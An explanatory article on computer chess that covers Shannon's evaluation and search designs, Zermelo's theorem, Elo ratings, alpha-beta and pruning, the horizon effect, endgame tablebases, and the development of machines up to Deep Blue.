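# Chess as a test of machine strategy, and what it means for a machine to see further ahead than a human opponent

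## Chess as a problem for a machine

Chess is a board game in which two players each try to trap the other's king. It was one of the first tasks calling for judgement that people gave to computers, and the first widely watched contest in which machines came to plan better than any person. An engine is a program built only to play chess; Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are two of the best known. Because engines look further ahead than their human opponents, writers on artificial intelligence often use them to illustrate what people would face if a machine could plan better than they could in general. The accuracy of this comparison depends on what kind of game chess is and what ratings of playing strength mean.

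Chess has few rules. Under the International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns on a board of 64 squares. White moves first, and the players alternate. One turn by one side is a ply, and two plies make a full move. A rook moves any distance along a row or column, a bishop any distance along a diagonal, and a queen either way. A knight jumps to one of the nearest squares that are not on its own row, column or diagonals, and a king moves one square. Pawns move forward, capture diagonally, and become a stronger piece when they reach the far edge. A piece captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square, and the captured piece leaves the board.

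A king under attack is in check, and the player must end the attack on the next move by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. If no legal move does this, the position is checkmate and the player loses. Many games end before checkmate because a player who sees no hope resigns. If the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, the position is stalemate and the game is a draw. The game is also a draw if the players agree to one, or if neither side could ever give checkmate. A player may claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The draw is automatic at five occurrences or seventy-five such moves by each side. A win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing.

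Pieces differ in power, and the customary scale is the one that Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave: queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, knight 3, pawn 1. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a number that a computer could calculate from a position without looking any further ahead, which is what chess programmers mean by an evaluation. His example amounts to working out a total T for each side,

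T = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M,

and subtracting Black's total from White's. The first six letters count the side's pieces of each kind, from king (K) to pawn (P), with N for the knights. D, S and I count its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of them weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves it has available. Shannon noted that many more terms belonged in the sum. The king gets 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough estimates, and said of all such principles that they hold only statistically: probably every one has counterexamples.

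Those counterexamples often come from tactics, the short forcing sequences in which each move leaves the opponent few replies. If a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the king must usually move out of check, and the knight then takes the queen. Strategy concerns lasting advantages, such as a rook on a column clear of pawns, or an enemy pawn that no other pawn can protect. Shannon put strategic factors into the evaluation and left tactical ones to the examination of particular moves, because an evaluation made halfway through an exchange of queens would count one side as a queen ahead just before the other side recaptures. He conceded that there is no sharp line between the two. He considered an effect long-term if it outlasts the sequences a player calculates, so the boundary depends on how far ahead the player calculates. For example, a weakness that costs a pawn twenty plies later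 is strategic for a player who calculates six plies, but becomes tactical if the player can calculate all twenty.

### Why the game suits a machine

Both players see the whole board and know every earlier move, a condition that game theorists call perfect information. Chess involves no chance, and its rules fix every legal move and do not change during play, so a program can generate future positions exactly. Each game divides a single point between the players, which makes one side's gain the other's loss. A program can therefore safely plan for the reply that is worst for it.

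Shannon had other reasons for considering chess the ideal starting point. Its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and turns suit a digital computer. He added that people generally believed skilful play required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to narrow their definition of thinking.

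### A theorem that does not help anyone play

Every position in a game of this kind has a definite value. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the founding paper on the question in 1913. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) gives the modern form of the result, which is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

A game tree contains every position reachable from a given one, with a branch for each legal move. It is finite because the drawing rules eventually end every game. Each final position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, and these results determine the results of earlier positions, one ply at a time. When White is to move, the position is a White win if some move leads to a White win, a draw if no move does but one leads to a draw, and a Black win otherwise. The same rule applies with the colours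 exchanged when Black is to move. Repeating this back to the root of the tree gives every position exactly one result.

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and found no backward reasoning in it. Zermelo allowed games to go on for ever and mainly wanted to know how long a forced win can take. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because in a longer win some position would occur twice, and the winner could have played at its first appearance what he played at its second. Dénes König objected in 1927 that this assumes the opponent also replies the same way both times, and László Kalmár repaired the proof soon afterwards. Kalmár also clearly stated the threefold division now named after Zermelo.

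This result does not provide a way to choose a move. Zermelo wrote at the outset that he was not dealing with any method of practical play, and Shannon described the result as in effect an existence theorem. Shannon illustrated this with a version of chess in which a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of a position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either. White can therefore always at least draw, but the proof does not show what White should do on the first move.

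Neither Zermelo nor Shannon knew the value of the starting position in chess. Zermelo left the question open, remarking that an exact answer would rob chess of its character as a game. Shannon guessed that the position was a draw, based on the experience of masters. The world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine, for example, had produced 25 draws in 34 games. Chess leaves room for skill because each position has a value that the players don't know. Shannon observed that for two perfect players, the smallest winning advantage would be as good as immediate checkmate, and one would resign or both would agree to a draw before the first move. For other players, it is much easier to win with an extra queen than with an extra pawn.

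### Shannon's estimate and his two designs

The whole tree is too large to mark. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a figure the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had derived from master games. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 full moves gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game every microsecond would need "over 10^90 years" to choose its first move, though his own figures give more than 10^106 years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position. There are far fewer positions than games, since many different games pass through the same position, but he still estimated about 10^43 positions.

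A chess program must stop short of the end of the game and evaluate the positions it has reached. Shannon's type A design examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, scores the final positions, and works back, assuming that White picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. In his example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

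Shannon expected a machine that searched to a fixed depth to be slow and weak. Looking three full moves ahead would take about 10^9 evaluations, and at one per microsecond, which he thought very optimistic for the hardware of the day, each turn would take more than 16 minutes. The machine would also stop searching at that depth even in the middle of an exchange or with a king in check.

Shannon's type B design adds two tests. The first checks whether a position is quiet, with no piece about to be captured. The program follows each sequence for at least two moves, then stops when it reaches a quiet position or after about ten moves. The second test selects which moves to examine. It scores checks, captures and attacks high and quiet defensive moves lower, and it requires a higher score as the sequence gets longer, which keeps the search tree narrow. This is closer to how strong players work.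 One master whom de Groot asked to think aloud considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all before choosing a move. The second test may, however, discard the strongest move because it seems to give away a piece.

Shannon preferred type B, and most early programmers agreed with him. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, that preference lasted until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms, including alpha-beta, made type A programs stronger. Most engines today are closer to type A but keep some of type B's selectivity. Shannon himself had advised against copying human players too closely. He wrote that a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing familiar patterns, and should calculate more than people do.

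### What a rating means

Claims about the strength of players and engines nearly always come as Elo ratings. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the system that the United States Chess Federation had used since 1960 and FIDE since 1970. Arpad Elo, a physicist, wanted a scale on which a difference between two ratings converts into an expected score. In the form now usual, a player A with rating Ra who meets a player B with rating Rb can expect

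E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

points per game. Equal players expect half a point each. With a gap of 400 points the odds are ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* puts it, and the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 9%. With a gap of 800 the exponent is 2, so the weaker player expects 1/(1 + 100), which is just under 1%. That is about one point in a hundred games, and the formula leaves open whether the point comes from one win or from two draws.

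The 400 in the denominator of Elo's formula is twice the width of the 200-point classes into which the American federation already sorted its players. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain that Elo wanted a player rated one class above an opponent to score about 75%. Using 400 gives 76%, which was close enough.

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score. Under FIDE's rating regulations (2023), the multiplier is 20 for most established players rated below 2400, so beating an equally rated opponent earns 10 points. A rating can also be calculated from results. By FIDE's table, a score of 75% against opponents who average 2000 gives a performance rating of 2193. The table rounds the weaker player's expected score to zero when the rating gap exceeds 735 points, although the formula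 never reaches zero.

Elo ratings predict results reasonably well within one pool of players. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared the predictions with 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010 and found that real results followed a curve of the same general shape. But the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave each prediction unchanged. A rating on its own therefore has no meaning outside the pool of players whose games produced it.

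FIDE's rating pool consists of people playing under tournament conditions. Engine rating lists are based only on games between computers, according to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*. Online sites have their own pools and often calculate ratings differently. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that Lichess and Chess.com use different versions of Glicko, a later system than Elo's, and that Lichess starts newcomers at 1500 while Chess.com lets them choose their first rating.

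The resulting discrepancies can be very large. A contributor to the forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* reported that an engine named Zahak was rated 3270 on CCRL, an engine rating list, but about 2400 on Lichess in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Zahak had four processors on Lichess and one on CCRL, so weaker hardware cannot account for the lower rating. Ratings also differ between engine lists. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman noted that CCRL and a rival list roughly match near 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur strength. He attributed this difference to the software that computes the ratings.

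Human players' ratings can change by administrative decision, without any change in how well they play. In March 2024, FIDE gave every player rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). The English federation left its own ratings alone and had to publish a new conversion, which de Coverly (2024) passed on in a forum post. It multiplies English ratings up to 1750 by 0.6 and adds 700, and treats the two ratings as equal above that. An English rating of 1500 thus became equivalent to a FIDE rating of 1600.

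Two rating pools can be linked only through games between their members. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines from controlled matches, enters some of them on Lichess for this purpose, but still warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. Elo's formula therefore can't be applied to the 800-point difference between an engine rated 3500 on an engine list and a grandmaster rated 2700 by FIDE, and the 1% expected score it would give the grandmaster is not a valid forecast.

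## How an engine searches future moves

Shannon's type A design cuts the game tree off at a fixed depth, scores the positions there and works back from those scores to choose a move. Most of what programmers have added since either saves work, so that the engine can search deeper, or corrects mistakes caused by cutting the search off.

### Minimax

Programmers call this method of working back through the tree "minimax", because White maximizes the score and Black minimizes it. In the small tree below, White has two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each, and White has two moves after each reply, which makes eight sequences of three plies. The evaluation scores each final position in pawns, with positive numbers in White's favour.

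| White's move | Black's reply | Scores of the two final positions | White's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +3, +5 | +5 |
| A | a2 | +6, −1 | +6 |
| B | b1 | +2, +4 | +4 |
| B | b2 | +9, +7 | +9 |

The calculation starts from the last decision. White takes the higher number of each pair, which gives the right-hand column. One ply earlier, Black chooses the reply with the lower result, which is a1 (+5) after A and b1 (+4) after B. White therefore plays A, which is worth +5.

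The highest score in the tree, +9, comes after move B, but White can reach it only if Black makes a mistake, and minimax scores each move on the assumption that Black makes none. The result is also only as accurate as the evaluation, because the +5 that decides the move is one of the eight estimates, carried back unchanged.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while evaluating fewer positions. On the same tree, a program starts with A and a1, evaluates both final positions and finds that a1 is worth +5, so Black can hold White to +5 after A. The program then turns to a2, where the first final position scores +6. White can now get at least +6 after a2, so Black will prefer a1 whatever the remaining position scores. White would ignore a lower score, and a higher one would only give Black more reason to avoid a2. The program therefore skips that position and values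 A at +5.

The program next examines B and b1, where the scores of +2 and +4 give +4. Black can therefore hold White to +4 after B, which is less than the +5 that A is worth. Since Black picks the lower result, b2 cannot raise the value of B, so the program skips b2 and both positions behind it. It has evaluated five of the eight positions, and it would have chosen A whatever the scores of the three it skipped.

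Alpha-beta pruning is named after two bounds that the program tracks as it searches the tree. Alpha is the minimum score White can already guarantee, and beta is the maximum score Black can already hold White to. The program stops searching a position as soon as its value can no longer fall between the two.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. Had the program started with B and b2, and later taken a2 before a1, it would have evaluated all eight positions. The best case is a search that tries the best move first everywhere. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Michael Levin pointed out in 1961 that with b moves in every position and a depth of n plies, the number of final positions then falls from b^n to

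b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round n/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. With 35 moves per position and 8 plies, plain minimax has to evaluate 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta at its best needs 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. At a million positions a second, that is the difference between 26 days and three seconds.

The exponent halves because the program only has to prove that White can get at least a certain score and that White can't get more. The first proof needs one good White move at each turn but every Black reply, while the second needs every White move but only one good Black reply to each. Each proof therefore branches only at every other ply. The −1 is there because the two proofs share a single line of play, which would otherwise be counted twice. As a result, a program can look about twice as far ahead for roughly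 the same effort.

No program orders moves perfectly, because that would require knowing the best moves before the search. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* suggests a quick approximation: evaluate the position after each move and sort the moves by the result. It adds that the best case corresponds reasonably well to how alpha-beta pruning usually behaves. Chess programs also try winning captures early, along with quiet moves that have just worked well in neighbouring branches.

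### Using the clock and the memory

An eight-ply search takes an unpredictable amount of time, and if time runs out halfway, the program may not have reached the best move yet. Iterative deepening removes this danger. According to Stockfish's developers, the engine searches to depth 1, then starts again with depth 2, then 3, and so on. When time runs out, it has the best move from the last completed search.

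Repeating the search at each new depth adds little work. In a full tree with 35 moves per position, all the earlier rounds together have only about 3% as many final positions as the last one. The earlier rounds also save at least as much work as they add, because the engine tries the best moves from one round first in the next, and alpha-beta depends on good move ordering.

An engine can also waste effort by searching the same position in many places in the tree. White can bring out a knight and then a bishop, or the bishop and then the knight, and if Black's replies are the same, both sequences reach the same position. Chess players call this a transposition. To avoid repeating work, the program stores the positions it has searched in a block of memory called a transposition table, along with each position's score, how deep it searched to get that score, and the best move it found. When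 the position turns up again, the program reuses the score if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, the stored move is still a good one to try first. Stockfish's developers recommend a table of 192 mebibytes for a blitz game on a single processor thread, and as much memory as the user can spare for long analysis.

### The horizon effect

Quiescence search is the modern form of Shannon's test for quiet positions, which keeps a program from evaluating a position halfway through an exchange. Where the main search ends, the program continues to examine captures, and sometimes a few checks, until the position is quiet. The player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation, since captures aren't compulsory in chess. Most positions have few captures, and these soon run out, so the extra search stays small.

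Quiescence search doesn't help when one side can postpone a loss with moves that the opponent must answer. These moves can delay the loss beyond the depth of the search, so the program scores the position as if that side had avoided it. Hans Berliner, a pioneer of computer chess, named this the horizon effect in 1973. In the following position, it is White's turn. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, with N or n for a knight.

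```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  B  k  p  .  .  .  .  .
6  .  p  .  p  .  n  .  p
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  P  .  P  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  P  .  P
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White has a bishop and four pawns, and Black has a knight and four pawns, so material is level on Shannon's scale. But Black's king attacks the bishop on a7, which has no safe square to move to. White's best option is to take the pawn on b6 and let Black recapture, which leaves White behind by the value of two pawns.

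A program searches this position two plies deep, then follows captures, and counts only material. If White makes a king move, Black takes the bishop, for a score of −3. Taking on b6 scores −2. Pushing the e-pawn to e5 attacks the knight. If Black then takes the bishop, White takes the knight and stays level, so Black's best reply is to capture the e5 pawn with the d-pawn. That uses up the two plies. White chooses not to capture anything, and the program records a score of −1. Black can still take the bishop next, but the search stops before that capture.

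The program plays the pawn to e5 and loses it. On its next turn, it delays the loss of the bishop again by pushing the other pawn to g5. That pawn attacks the knight, Black's h-pawn captures it, and the score is −2, against −3 for giving up the bishop for a pawn at once. The program then has no useful delays left, so it loses the bishop for the b-pawn anyway, and White is four points behind instead of two. A program searching six plies would look past both pawn sacrifices and take on b6 immediately, though a longer series of delays would defeat that search too.

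The usual remedy is an extension, in which the program searches some moves, especially checks, more deeply than the current round requires. A check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so following it takes little computation, and many serious losses begin with one. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, used extensions heavily.

### Pruning on a guess

Stockfish's developers estimate that an engine examining every move, even at millions of positions per second, would get to depth 8 or perhaps 10. Engines go deeper by neglecting moves that look bad.

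Null-move pruning reduces the computation spent on the many positions in which one side has already blundered. The program lets the side that is ahead pass, then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If that side is still so far ahead after its opponent gets two turns in a row that the opponent would have avoided the position earlier, the program drops the branch. This relies on the fact that making a move is nearly always better than passing. It fails in zugzwang, a situation in which every legal move makes the player's position worse. Zugzwang is most common when few pieces remain, so programmers usually restrict the technique in those positions.

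Late-move reductions cut the time spent on moves that come late in the program's ordering. If the ordering is good, the best move is usually among the first few, so the program searches those to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a late move scores better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth.

Unlike alpha-beta, both techniques can change the engine's choice of move. A quiet move whose point only appears at full depth may get a shallow search and a poor score. In practice the engine still benefits, because the time saved lets it search deeper elsewhere. Stockfish's developers measure the effect by the average factor by which the number of positions searched grows with each ply. For version 15.1 at high depths, this is about 1.5. At that rate, a search of fifty plies covers about 640 million positions, while a full tree with 35 moves per position would have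 some 10^77. The developers admit that, until it reaches high depths, the engine misses some short forced mates that plain minimax would have found at much lower depths.

### What "depth 30" means

An engine that reports "depth 30" has reached the thirtieth round of iterative deepening. Depth is counted in plies, so thirty is fifteen full moves. A search of every move to depth 9 would always find a mate in five, which takes nine plies (five moves by the winner and four by the loser). An engine that uses pruning and reductions may miss the mate at that depth. In a depth-30 search, most branches end well short of thirty plies, while extensions carry some beyond that. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* therefore describes depth as the number of plies a search looks ahead "nominally".

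Even the nominal depth depends on the programmers. A 2018 change made Stockfish search slightly less deeply in certain circumstances, so the displayed depth sometimes went down during a search, which confused users. Joost VandeVondele, one of the developers, went back to displaying the round number. He wrote that the depth printed "is anyway a convention", in a note preserved in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20181101-1500* (2018).

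Many engines also report a second number, the selective depth. Richard Delorme, who wrote the engine Amoeba, computes it as the greatest depth the quiescence search has reached. In *calculating seldepth* (Delorme and elcabesa, 2019), he agreed that neither number is closely related to the average depth of the search.

For one engine on one position, a higher depth means more work and usually a better move, but depths aren't reliably comparable between engines. In *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?* (Ajedrecista and syzygy, 2023), a forum user reported that Stockfish reached 50 plies from the starting position in ten minutes on an old computer, while most other engines reached 30 to 40. Ronald de Man, a programmer known for his work on endgames who posts as syzygy, replied that anyone can make an engine report huge depths by adding pruning and reductions without caring whether they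 hurt its play.

### Working backwards from checkmate

When only a few pieces remain, a program can use an endgame tablebase instead of estimates. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) defines a tablebase as a database that holds, for each position, the result under perfect play, the best moves and the distance to that result. Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, working backward from the ends of games. This process marks the game tree as Zermelo's theorem describes, but only for a small part of chess.

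In the endgame of king and rook against king, a program can work backward from checkmate. With Black's king on a8, White's king on b6 and White's rook on c8, Black is in checkmate, and the program marks the position as lost. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's turn, White wins in one by playing it to c8. With the rook on c1, Black's king on b8 and Black to move, the king's only legal move is to a8, so Black is lost there as well. If Black's king is on b8 but the rook is on c2 and it is White's turn, White has no immediate mate but can move the rook to c1 and reach the previous position, so White wins in two.

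The program repeats the procedure over every arrangement of the three pieces. When a pass over the table yields no new wins or losses, every position still unmarked is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, and pawn promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program must build the tables for those positions first.

A player with the finished table needs no evaluation and hardly any look-ahead. The player can look up the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result, taking the shortest route when winning and the longest when losing. Engines also use the tables during an ordinary search. Stockfish scores a won tablebase position at 200 pawns, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each ply needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 therefore means that the engine has found a forced line of fifty plies to an ending that is certainly won.

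### Seven pieces and the start on eight

Tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the seven-piece set in de Man's Syzygy format took five months to compute on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

Solving eight-piece endings is about a hundred times harder than solving seven-piece ones. Lichess' *Op1* puts the number of legal positions at 3.8 × 10^16 for eight pieces, compared with 4.2 × 10^14 for seven. In February 2026 Lichess announced a partial set of eight-piece tables, computed by the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, which had already been online for a while as an experiment. The set covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece ending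 that is already in the tables. The program that builds the set can therefore skip most of the other eight-piece tables it would otherwise have to build first.

These positions make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in real games, since every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns. The data take up 63 tebibytes. Bourzutschky, in the United States, and his collaborator, in Europe, didn't have fibre internet at home, so they sent three hard drives instead. Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece set in the near future.

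Bourzutschky has separately computed many eight-piece endings without pawns. In *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), de Man judged that a large part of that work seemed to be done and called it the easy part. In May 2026 he released a program that can in principle build the complete set on ordinary hardware, which he announced, writing as syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. Its first two tables were six knights against a bare king and four knights against two rooks. The second took under six hours. That table is small because identical pieces are interchangeable, and the largest tables are 48 times bigger. He expected the full set to need 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes and didn't expect anyone to complete it by the end of 2030.

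In the same thread (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026), Urban Koistinen, another programmer, thought he could compute the whole set in about three years with 150 large hard disks, at five hours per table, and planned to try that summer. De Man thought five hours was far too optimistic. He counted 2,520 tables, of which the hardest are the 792 with exactly one pawn. At a month each, those 792 alone would take a single machine 66 years.

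Even a complete set would leave the game as a whole unsolved, since play begins with 32 pieces on the board.

### Wins hundreds of moves long

The tables contain forced wins much longer than any found by hand. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists the records, which depend on where the count stops. Depth to mate is the number of moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion leads to a simpler won ending, whichever comes first.

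| Pieces on the board | Longest known win, in full moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | mate |
| 6 | 262 | mate |
| 7 | 549 | mate |
| 7 | 517 | conversion |
| 8 (tables incomplete) | 584 | conversion |

Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion because a few easy moves at the start can inflate a count to mate. In the 549-move win, for example, a pawn becomes a knight after six moves, and the difficult part starts only then. Some people had expected eight pieces to produce a mate in more than a thousand moves. The record he found in 2022, 584 moves, was only slightly longer than the old ones, though most eight-piece tables with pawns don't exist yet. That figure counts only the moves to mate or conversion, so the full mate takes at least that long.

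In the record position, White has a rook, two bishops and a pawn against Black's queen and pawn, a lead of 12 to 10 on Shannon's scale. The white pawn on h2 and the black pawn on h3 block each other, although ChessBase describes the position as one of the pawnless endings. In a note reproduced in *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (Halbersma and syzygy, 2024), Bourzutschky reports that two independent programs confirmed the result.

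Black is lost from the start, whatever he plays, but loses no material for 583 moves. The kings move around the board, Black's queen gives check after check, and the two pawns never move. A person playing Black would see no captured piece or weakened pawn to suggest that the game was already lost.

An engine searching forward wouldn't find the win either, because it lies 1,167 plies away. Even if the engine considered an average of only 1.5 moves per ply, it would have to search about 10^205 positions. Retrograde analysis finds the win because the program works backward from the end of the game and doesn't have to select which positions to examine.

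Engines can fail to recognize even much shorter wins. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an ending that Black wins by moving a rook to a2. A strong engine without the tablebase chose the right move but rated Black only slightly better, so someone relying on it could easily have concluded that there was no win.

Champions have missed such things in their own games. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black's only drawing move at move 66 was a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and Lichess reports that the new tables confirm it. Lichess also cites a nine-piece ending between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian in 2012, which Bourzutschky's method can solve too. It is a win for White, but both players and a commentator overlooked parts of it.

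In a real game, Black could stop the record win by claiming a draw under the fifty-move rule, because hundreds of moves pass without a capture or pawn move. The Syzygy tables account for this by counting the moves to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the rule's counter. Move limits also prevent far shorter wins in human play. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)* describes a tournament game, Gorkov against Golubenko, that was drawn after 228 moves under the automatic 75-move rule, although the tablebases show a forced mate in 39 from the final position.

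## From the first programs to the defeat of the world champion

In 1948 Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised a chess program that no computer of the time could run. It considered every move and every reply, followed some lines further, and scored each resulting position. In 1951 Turing tried to adapt it to the Ferranti Mark 1, a computer in Manchester, but failed. In the summer of 1952 he worked out its moves on paper in a game against the computer scientist Alick Glennie, who won. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes it as possibly the first computer chess game on record.

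The first chess programs that ran on computers could not play the full game. Dietrich Prinz's program, which ran on the Ferranti Mark 1 from November 1951, could only solve positions with a mate in two moves. In 1956 MANIAC, a computer at Los Alamos, beat a novice in 23 moves at a simplified version of chess.

Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT, wrote Mac Hack VI in 1966. It evaluated about 10 positions per second, so it followed Shannon's type B design and examined only moves that looked plausible. In 1967 it checkmated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence. The same year it became the first computer to win a game in a human tournament, beating a player rated 1510. By the end of 1968 its rating was 1529, close to the American average.

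The return to type A came with programs from Northwestern University, written chiefly by Larry Atkin and David Slate. In July 1976 their Chess 4.5 scored 5–0 in a tournament section for players rated 1600 to 1799, and in February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open with five wins and a loss. Its successor, Chess 4.7, lost a match to the Scottish international master David Levy in 1978 by 3½–1½. Chess 4.5 owed much of its strength to its hardware. It played more than one rating class (200 points) better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. Hsu (1999) regarded all later chess machines as clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another.

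Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with circuits designed only to play chess. In 1982, searching about eight plies ahead, it became the first computer to reach the American chess federation's master level. Thompson also played Belle against itself at different search depths and found that each additional ply added about 200 rating points and required about six times the speed.

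Tournament ratings overstated how well these machines would do against an opponent who had prepared for them. In April 1984 Levy played Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, and won 4–0. Hsu considered the two comparable in strength and attributed the score to Levy's skill at exploiting weaknesses typical of computers.

Feng-hsiung Hsu had started building his own machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. He fitted the circuits that generate moves onto one chip, where HiTech, a rival machine at the same university, used 64. His work led to Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second and followed forcing lines more deeply than other lines. In November 1988 it scored 6½ out of 8 in a strong tournament and shared first place with Tony Miles, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess). In the same tournament it beat Bent Larsen, who became the first grandmaster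 to lose a tournament game to a computer. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won both games of an exhibition match against it in October 1989. That December it beat Levy 4–0.

By then Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell had moved to IBM, where they estimated how fast a machine would have to be to equal Kasparov. He was about 350 rating points ahead of Deep Thought, and they added 200 because he had studied all its games. At 200 points per ply, making up 550 points takes about three more plies, and each ply takes six times the speed:

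700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second.

### The first match and the repairs

The first version of Deep Blue had 216 chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. It met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the opening game on 10 February. No computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion at tournament speed, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. The program Chess Genius had beaten Kasparov in 1994, but in a rapid game.

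Kasparov won the second game, and the next two were draws. In the fifth, Deep Blue's team declined his offer of a draw after 23 moves, and the machine lost. In the sixth, Kasparov slowly gained space while Deep Blue made moves that achieved very little. At the end, its pieces were crammed into one corner and it could do nothing useful except shuffle its king. Kasparov won the match 4–2.

The last game had little to do with simple mistakes, which computers make less often than people do. According to Hsu, Kasparov found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge during the first four games and then played to exploit them, much as Levy had in 1984. More speed would not have closed those gaps. The team judged the search good enough and spent most of the 15 months before the rematch improving how the machine evaluated positions.

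In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the changes made after the 1996 match. A new chip recognized over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. Several of the new features addressed specific problems in the 1996 games or in test games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. He had beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the first match, which did much to persuade the team to take him on as a consultant. The chip could also detect repeated positions, and the new machine had more than twice as many chips as the old one. An automated tool showed that the weights the team had set by hand for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, so the team raised them.

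Hsu also wanted to be able to respond during the match, as a human player does. The team could therefore adjust the weight of each feature in software, and did so between the 1997 games.

### Inside the 1997 machine

In 1997, Deep Blue was a parallel computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies further, reaching about a million, and the chips searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them. The processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth. This let the team put the most complicated search rules in software without slowing the machine down.

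Each of Deep Blue's chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so together they could in theory have searched about a billion. During the match, the average was 126 million for searches that lasted more than a minute. The speed was around 100 million in tactical positions and approached 200 million in quiet ones. Much of the hardware's capacity was wasted because the search is hard to divide evenly, since one line of play may end immediately while another grows very large. The average was still close to the 150 million that the builders had estimated they needed.

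In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies. Campbell and colleagues call this insurance against simple errors, and they left out null-move pruning because they had too little evidence that it was safe. Along forcing lines the search reached about 40 plies, by their estimate. The machine gave a line a fraction of a ply in credit for each forced reply, and extended the line once the credit from several such moves was large enough. These extensions reduced the ordinary search depth by about two plies. The builders thought they were worth the lost depth after Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than the machine.

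The evaluation was a sum of separate values, like Shannon's, but the team had chosen thousands of terms and set most of the weights by hand. To score rooks, for example, the chip went through the board column by column and looked up a value that depended on five things: the number of rooks without a pawn of their own in front of them, whether the column held a friendly pawn, whether it held an enemy pawn, how well the opponent guarded the column, and how central it was. That made 192 combinations for each side. A rook behind its own pawn usually scored badly, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the value it would have on an open column, because the capture might open the column.

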